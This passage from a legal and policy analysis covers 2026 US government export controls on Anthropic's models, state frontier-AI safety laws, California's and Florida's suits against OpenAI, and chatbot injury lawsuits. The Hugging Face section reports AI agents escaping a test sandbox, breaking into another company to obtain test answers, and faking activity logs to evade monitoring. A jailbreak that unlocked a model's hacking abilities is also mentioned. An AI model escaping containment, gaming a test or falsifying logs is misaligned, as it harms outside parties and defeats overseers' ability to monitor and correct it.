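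The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

On June 26 Lutnick let approved companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had also added safeguards against the technique Amazon's researchers had found.

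OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its GPT-5.6 models the day the order was partly lifted. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default," according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By July 8 the administration had cleared the models for broad release.

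### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this through public rules, but it can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a license for the transactions named in the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as in the Anthropic order. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says the order was also the first time Commerce had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

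If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign engineers fairly well if they handle the models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. It fits customers much less well, because they type questions and receive answers while the weights stay on a server.

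Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access from abroad. Rozenshtein infers that members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

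Commerce could argue that access does transfer technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation seems similar, because it also takes laborious work to extract the technology.

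Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, which is that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack may itself be controlled technology. That argument would justify restricting dangerous answers. To justify cutting foreigners off from every answer, including help with a tax form, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The two sides disagree about whether the filters could.

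Commerce cited two provisions, and neither clearly authorizes the order. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, so it can't easily support a ban that covers a Canadian accountant. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits better but still requires an export.

A company has few ways to argue all this in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge can't use that law to strike down an export order as arbitrary. That was one of the grounds on which Anthropic beat the Pentagon in California. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency plainly exceeded its powers. But for the second kind of claim, the federal appeals court in Washington required a violation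 of a clear and specific prohibition in the statute when it ruled on a Chinese textile company's challenge to export restrictions in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). Arguing that "release" has a narrower meaning than Commerce thinks may not meet that standard.

Judges also hesitate to interfere with national security decisions while a case is pending. In April, the same court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. It described the harm to the company as a contained financial risk and was reluctant to manage military procurement during a war. Courts can also be too slow to rule before an order is lifted. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the Commerce order on June 23, and Lutnick lifted it a week later, probably leaving the court little to decide. The government can therefore use the same power again without having to find out whether its first use was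 lawful.

### A real danger or a disfavored company?

The government had some reason for alarm. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Five other companies testing Fable 5 also found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical article from a progressive think tank, accepts that the intervention may have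 been legitimate and another administration might have done something similar.

Anthropic described the same finding very differently. It said that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the few flaws the model found were minor and already known. Other public models could find them without any jailbreak, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which Commerce placed no controls. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by R Street, who reviewed the findings, also thought they showed ordinary defensive work.

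The history between the two sides also makes an innocent explanation of the export order harder to take on trust. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Judge Lin found that he and Trump had punished the company for its views less than four months before the order. Her findings are not direct evidence of Lutnick's motives, because she was ruling on different officials' use of a different power.

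The restriction on GPT-5.6 is the best evidence against the claim that the administration was only targeting Anthropic as an enemy. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took it to show that the order against Anthropic was the start of a general policy, not a special case. The administration still treated the two companies unequally, sending OpenAI a request before launch but Anthropic a binding order three days after launch. This difference may be innocent, since Fable 5 was already public and, if Sacks is right, Anthropic had turned down a request.

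GPT-5.5 is a more useful comparison because it was available to customers at the same time as Fable 5. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, attackers could switch to it, and controlling Fable 5 alone did little for security. If Fable 5 was much more dangerous, the government's testers should have been able to show that. Commerce has published no findings on either model.

The order's scope is also a poor fit for the stated danger. American criminals can misuse a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and nothing in the order stopped an American user from forwarding answers abroad. Yet it barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. To me, this looks more like officials hurriedly using the only power they had, export law, which doesn't cover Americans, than a plan to hurt the company. There is fairly strong evidence that officials had received a worrying report,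 but only weak evidence that the report justified what they did. Hostility toward Anthropic may have made them more willing to act on it.

### Strict with one firm and lenient with another

Suppose two developers have models with the same flaw, and the Commerce Secretary sends a letter to only one. Under a law with a published threshold, the penalized company could show that its rival had also crossed it. Without a threshold, the secretary can say that the cases differ, and if he doesn't have to state his findings, nobody outside the government can check that claim. Because he has no duty to treat like cases alike, the company could still lose after proving that the cases were identical, unless it could also prove an unconstitutional motive.

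Anthropic did prove such a motive against the Pentagon, but it had unusual evidence because Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media. A more discreet official could act on the same motive and leave much less evidence.

Leniency is even harder to detect, because "is informed" letters are confidential and the Commerce Department can decide not to send one without creating any document. The FTC, by contrast, published its reasons for dropping the Rytr order.

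Officials have good reasons for some secrecy and discretion. Attackers could learn from a detailed public threshold which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to pass the test. And if a model already available to hundreds of millions of people turns out to be dangerous, officials can't spend months writing a rule. But they could still give the company their reasons in confidence, and let a judge examine the evidence in private soon after an emergency order takes effect.

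This power also makes the government's requests harder to refuse, because after June 12 developers knew what could happen if they declined. The Center for American Progress therefore argues that the administration now runs a licensing system in practice, and FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political right. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and applies after release.

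The main objection is that the June executive order disclaims licensing and that developers remain legally free to release their models. Another article in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any permit requirement without a basis in statute. That may be true of a formal requirement, but when a company goes along with an informal request, there is no requirement for a court to block. The word "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because an applicant for a license normally knows what it has to show and gets a decision it can appeal.

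Relatively few of the critics object to the power itself. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a procedure for emergency orders. R Street is more worried about precedent, since any later administration could use the same kind of letter against any company it finds inconvenient. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly approves one party's national committee, but not the other's, for early access to a new model before an election.

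### The unpublished testing framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework around August 1. On August 4 it went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to release it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the preview largely excluded developers of open-source models. A small company may have to follow rules that only its larger competitors have read. The administration has also told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to stop publishing its reviews of models while it implements the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

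The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access, and the legal authority for the arrangement (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages), citing national security, confidential business information and legal privilege, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on those grounds as of early November.

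The government did have to provide an index. It lists the seven-page framework and 28 other records, mostly emails, in which the government tells AI companies which partners it has cleared to use a model before release. These are dated June 25 to September 17, so officials were still approving early users more than two months after GPT-5.6 was cleared. The only record the government cited as the program's legal authority was a draft executive order dated May 24, nine days before the president signed the final version and nearly three weeks before the letter to Anthropic.

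## State AI safety laws and the attorneys general who enforce them

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic through a confidential letter, with no published threshold. Three states have instead passed laws with published thresholds and enforcers the president can't dismiss. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect in January 2027. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers, and in November California sued. But the title of its complaint cites an unfair competition law and a nuisance law, both decades older than the AI industry, rather than SB 53.

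### What the three laws require

All three laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. California's statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York uses the same definition, and Illinois uses a similar one.

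None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety. Each company chooses its own standards, and the state can penalize it for breaking them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach, arguing that companies hold much of the expertise, officials can check their claims, and the evidence from those checks will help legislators write better laws later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

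A company that promises more exposes itself to more liability, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to write a vague framework. New York's legislators may have seen this problem. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics.

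| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus file ownership details with the state and pay for the office that oversees the law | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit |
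| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

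The Illinois audit requirement is the largest substantive difference among the three statutes, but it does not apply in the law's first year. Only the disclosure filing and the whistleblower protections do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm also expects the three statutes to work as a national standard in practice, because a leading developer will operate in all three states.

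New York has gone furthest in funding oversight. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and divides the running costs among the large developers, so the office doesn't compete with other state programs for a budget. That could ease the lack of staff and expertise, which is one cause of weak enforcement, but the attorney general's lawyers still have to bring any case for penalties.

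The penalties are small everywhere. Late changes to California's SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. OpenAI was valued at more than $850 billion by mid-2026, according to Florida's lawsuit against the company, so one maximum fine would be roughly a millionth of its value. A fine that size can still hurt a company's reputation, and fines for repeated violations may add up, but the money alone will hardly affect a decision about whether to delay a model.

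### A single enforcer in each state

If the attorney general declines to act, nobody else can sue for these penalties. The New York statute rules out a private right of action, and so does the Illinois statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A newly elected attorney general can also drop a predecessor's case.

An attorney general has to learn of a violation before acting on it, and the laws differ on how that happens. California developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, part of the governor's administration. SB 53 allows but doesn't require that office to pass reports on to the attorney general. New York's office only has to "consider" sending them. Illinois has the simplest arrangement, because developers there report to the emergency agency and the attorney general at the same time, according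 to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

California and New York also exempt these reports from their public records laws. The public will get only a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The exemptions are reasonable because a detailed report could help attackers, but they also prevent journalists from finding out whether officials received a serious report and ignored it.

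Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check for violations other than incidents. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

From 2028, the three states will partly back each other up. Developers publish their frameworks online, so one false statement could violate all three laws, and each state's official could sue over it. However, Democrats held all three offices when the legislatures passed the laws, so all three officials might lose interest in the same case.

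### No known penalty under SB 53

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 sets no deadline for answering complaints, and the attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a result. His office may still be investigating, or it may have rejected the complaint or never looked at it closely.

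The dispute shows how hard it may be to enforce a standard that the defendant wrote. To win, the state would have to prove that OpenAI misread its own document. A company can also revise its framework afterward, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

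### Why the Hugging Face incident wasn't reportable

That hearing concerned a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the test answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

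A state official, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident requires serious harm, and nobody was hurt in this one. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and a materialized catastrophic risk counts only if it causes harm. The Assembly's committee analysis shows that legislators narrowed some of these categories to actual harm late in the process.

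Snow's answer is less clearly right about the remaining category, which doesn't require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The test they were in was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the state could have argued that the incident was reportable. OpenAI could have answered that stealing test answers is far from a disaster that kills 50 people. The statute doesn't explain how to measure an increase in risk.

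State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists what SB 53 left out, including yearly outside audits, a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties tied to the cost of a model's computing power. Audits might have exposed the weak test environment earlier, but that is a guess. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that by August the company wanted a stronger law.

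### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on September 30. His office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, 47 days after the subpoena.

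In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. Days after the attack, OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

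The subpoena matters because OpenAI's voluntary disclosure had left out the most important questions. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research study the incident, but Mission Local reports that they saw only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. In a lawsuit by the state, a judge can order the company to produce documents and its employees to testify.

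The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. If the state is right, some were serious, including intrusions into a foreign government's health database and into OpenAI's own critical systems. But the total doesn't show how many were this serious, because an agent that briefly reached a blocked website might count the same as one that broke into a database. OpenAI may have concealed the other incidents, or it may have decided to publish only those that affected outsiders. It could settle the question by releasing the full list.

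### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. On the fraud theory, Bonta compares OpenAI's conduct with its public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. OpenAI can reply that "robust" is too vague to be false, and that a promise of safeguards doesn't guarantee they will never fail. The claim will probably depend on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June and what the company was telling the public at the time.

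Bonta also objects that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because testers often have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do. A model that refuses to hack will look harmless even if it can. But removing safeguards is a reason to build a much stronger test environment, and the state's better argument is that OpenAI didn't build one.

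A public nuisance is an interference with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are blocked roads and polluted air. Bonta argues that unsafe AI tests endanger everyone who depends on a connected computer. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) lists the systems the state fears for, including power grids, hospitals and banks.

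Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of lawful products. California's case against OpenAI avoids that objection because it concerns the company's own activity, as a case over a factory leak would, and not a product that customers misused. But the July attack mainly harmed one platform and its customers, so the state has to convince a judge that the danger to everyone else is real and continuing.

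### What the state could win

Bonta wants court orders that would end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants restitution, OpenAI's profits from the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The total penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If the judge instead counts each misleading statement to a customer, and a hypothetical 100,000 Californians received one, the maximum is $500 million. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted the deceptive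 communications separately.

The orders matter more for safety than the money does. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test environments better or accept outside monitoring, and could hold the company in contempt if it disobeyed. But a judge isn't an expert on AI testing, and an order that fits the models of 2026 may be out of date by the time the appeals end.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company had already responded by publishing a technical report and a separate independent one, notifying the affected organizations and strengthening its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The spokesperson also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

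That objection has some weight, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their AI systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. But OpenAI's incident involved hundreds of agents, and the company failed to notice it. A prosecutor with limited staff can reasonably start with the worst known case. The charge of selective enforcement would become much stronger if Bonta learned of a similar incident at another company and did nothing.

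### Why Bonta used older law

Bonta hasn't explained in detail why he chose these statutes, but SB 53 has several disadvantages for a case like this. The emergency office had already said that the incident wasn't reportable. The framework rules concern catastrophic risk, so the state would have to connect a stolen test answer to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Its enforcement section provides for money penalties, but Bonta mainly wants to change how OpenAI tests its models.

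The older laws avoid most of these problems. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require a risk of catastrophe, allows a judge to issue orders, and covers conduct before 2026. SB 53 may still be useful in a case under that law, because California courts let a plaintiff use a breach of another statute to prove that a practice was "unlawful."

General law has disadvantages too. SB 53 would let the state point to a missing document and ask for a fine, while the suit against OpenAI could take years of argument over what "unfair" means. Other developers can read SB 53 to see what to publish, but they can't tell how secure a test environment has to be until a court rules. A settlement would leave the state's legal theory untested in court, which was Holyoak's objection in the Rytr case.

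### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta has a second source of influence over OpenAI that he lacks over most of its rivals. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. When the company reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, he agreed not to oppose the plan in return for written commitments. The nonprofit foundation kept control, and its safety committee kept the power to halt a model's release. On safety questions, directors of the business must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' returns. Delaware's attorney general, whose state had chartered OpenAI, obtained similar terms.

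The agreement gives Bonta a reason to ask what the safety committee knew about the escaped agents and what it did about them. If the committee knew nothing, the foundation may not be supervising the business as it promised. Bonta could also argue that OpenAI broke commitments on which his consent depended.

This leverage seems limited. Bonta had the most before he made the agreement, when he could still have gone to court to delay the whole restructuring. Investors have since relied on the new structure, and a judge would hesitate to undo it. The power to halt a release also does little about an internal test. Neither statute in the complaint's title concerns charities, so for now the agreement probably matters more in settlement talks than in court.

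### Florida's suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, a Republican, sued OpenAI first. His complaint, filed on June 1, 2026, concerns the ChatGPT chatbot, not internal testing. He alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. His legal theories, which closely match Bonta's, are public nuisance and violation of a general statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

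Uthmeier also named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant, alleging that he personally directed safety policy and chose which features to launch. A company can treat a penalty as a business cost, but an executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to delay a risky product. Florida will have to prove Altman's own part in the conduct, since running a company doesn't automatically make someone liable for everything it does. Suing a famous person also attracts attention, which an elected official may want for reasons unrelated to the case.

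Parts of the complaint look weak. Uthmeier objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping on a farm or in a tamale business don't mention that it makes mistakes, but ChatGPT has long displayed a notice on its screen that it can. His nuisance claim is also closer than Bonta's to the kind that failed in Oklahoma, because it concerns a lawful product that people chose to use. The allegations about children and suicide are much more serious and will depend on evidence about particular conversations.

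Uthmeier expressly disclaimed any federal claim, probably to stop OpenAI from moving the case from Florida state court to federal court.

By November, at least eight other states had followed, suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice from its chatbot, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

### Federal pressure on the states

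President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI. In it, he directed the Justice Department to create the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. He called for a national law that would override many state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place. Florida's case is therefore closer than California's to what the administration tolerates.

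An executive order can't override a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The National Law Review reports that a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general later urged Congress not to block state AI laws.

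The task force appears to have done little in court. The only action The National Law Review named in late July 2026 was the Justice Department's attempt to join an existing lawsuit against Colorado's rules on algorithmic decisions. Colorado's law was easier to challenge than California's SB 53 because it regulates decisions AI systems make about people, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans.

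SB 53 could still be challenged in court. One argument is that a single state can't regulate a national industry, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. A free speech argument might do better, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content. A developer could object to publishing its views on catastrophic risk for similar reasons.

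Bonta's suit is less exposed to federal preemption because it relies on laws that apply to every business. A House discussion draft, for example, would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years but leave general laws in force. OpenAI could still argue that an order from a San Francisco judge would in effect set testing rules for the whole country.

### How good a substitute are the states?

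The best argument for state enforcement is that no single politician can stop it. After *Slaughter*, the president can replace the FTC's commissioners, but he can't fire Bonta or Uthmeier. To end every state case, he would need Congress, the courts, or the cooperation of dozens of officials from both parties. Bonta and Uthmeier agree on little else, but both have sued the same company on similar theories, so a developer can't escape both by backing one party.

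Electing the attorney general separately from the governor also helps within a state. California's emergency office, which is under the governor, found that the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold, but Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation anyway. He and Governor Newsom are both Democrats, so Bonta's independence came from the structure of the state's government, not from party rivalry. He had to use a different law, which shows the limits of that independence, but an attorney general whom the governor could dismiss might not have tried to investigate at all.

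Limited resources are a serious weakness of state enforcement. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. Others may be working on the case, and the state can hire experts, but OpenAI can afford to spend far more on its defense. Most attorneys general have smaller offices than California's, but they can share the work by suing together, as states did against the tobacco and opioid companies. New York's fee on developers pays for the office that reviews their filings, and a state could use a similar fee to fund the lawyers who bring cases.

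Attorneys general are also politicians, and many later run for governor. Bonta announced his suit under the headline "It's the Golden State, not the Wild West," and Uthmeier opened his complaint by accusing OpenAI of a "web of deceit." Neither phrase proves bad faith, but an official who wants publicity would rather sue a famous company over a harm that voters understand than pursue a missing risk assessment. This may explain why so many states have sued OpenAI over its chatbot, while no SB 53 penalty case is publicly known. The states may duplicate each other's work on visible harms and neglect the duties meant to prevent a disaster.

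A state, like a president, can punish a company for political reasons. The company is somewhat better protected against a state, because an attorney general has to file a public complaint and prove it to a judge, whereas the Commerce Department could shut off Anthropic's models with a letter. But an investigation is costly even if no case results, and a company that operates nationally has to worry about 50 attorneys general. If several win, the company may face contradictory court orders.

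Judgments in state cases may last longer than the FTC's order against Rytr, which two commissioners could cancel by a vote. If OpenAI loses in San Francisco, or settles and a judge enters the settlement as a judgment, a later attorney general will have to ask the court to cancel the judgment. That attorney general could still neglect to check whether OpenAI is obeying it.

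## Lawsuits by injured users and families against chatbot makers

Injured users and bereaved families can sue a chatbot maker without waiting for an attorney general to act. They have filed dozens of such lawsuits in the United States since 2024, mostly under negligence and product liability law, which courts developed long before AI. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced an influential early ruling and then ended in a settlement. *Raine v. OpenAI* is pending in San Francisco, along with more than 30 similar cases. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of them.

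### The claims in *Garcia*

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in 2023 and came to treat a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character as a romantic partner. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. She alleged that the company designed its chatbots to pass for real people, offered them to children, and had no adequate safeguards when her son wrote about killing himself.

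The plaintiff sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology two months earlier. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, her claims were product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and violations of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices.

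### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed the victim a duty of reasonable care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury led to a loss the court can compensate. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it was foreseeable enough for holding the company responsible to be fair.

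Courts sometimes decide whether a company breached its duty of care by comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Suppose a safeguard that interrupts dangerous conversations would cost $10 million a year and prevent an expected two deaths, and a jury values each life at $8 million. The expected loss is $16 million, so a careful company would have installed the safeguard. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody can estimate P well for a new model, so the parties argue about what the company knew and what its competitors were doing.

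Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that product liability depends on whether the product is defective, not on whether the company behaved unreasonably. A plaintiff can argue that one unit was made incorrectly, that the whole design is unreasonably dangerous, or that the warnings were inadequate. The first argument rarely suits a chatbot because the company meant to release the model it released, so families rely on claims about design and warnings.

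California law gives injured users and their families two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second way helps families a great deal, because only the company has the test results.

These rules apply only to products. If a chatbot is a service, the family generally has to prove negligence, and the company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, so it's unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

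### Judge Conway's ruling on products and speech

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service, but McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) report that Conway treated it as a product because the alleged harms came from defects in its design. She did not extend this to ideas or expressions within the app, so a product claim could be based on the app's failure to check users' ages but not on a bad idea voiced by a character.

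The distinction between a product's design and its words is hard to apply to a chatbot, since designing one largely means training a model to produce some kinds of sentences and not others. A family that calls a chatbot dangerously flattering is complaining about both its design and its words.

The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. If it does, a court can impose liability for the words only under narrow exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, partly on free speech grounds. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech but wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech.

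Courts could reasonably decide either way on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Unlike Osbourne's song, which was written for a general audience, a chatbot's reply is addressed to one distressed person, and no employee chooses the words. But the Supreme Court has protected video games as speech even though they also respond to the player, and a developer that trains a model to be witty or cautious is arguably making expressive choices. Claims about age checks or missing parental controls could survive even if courts decide that the output is speech.

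Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. Other judges don't have to follow her decision, and no appeals court reviewed it. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on terms they haven't published.

### *Raine* and the San Francisco cases

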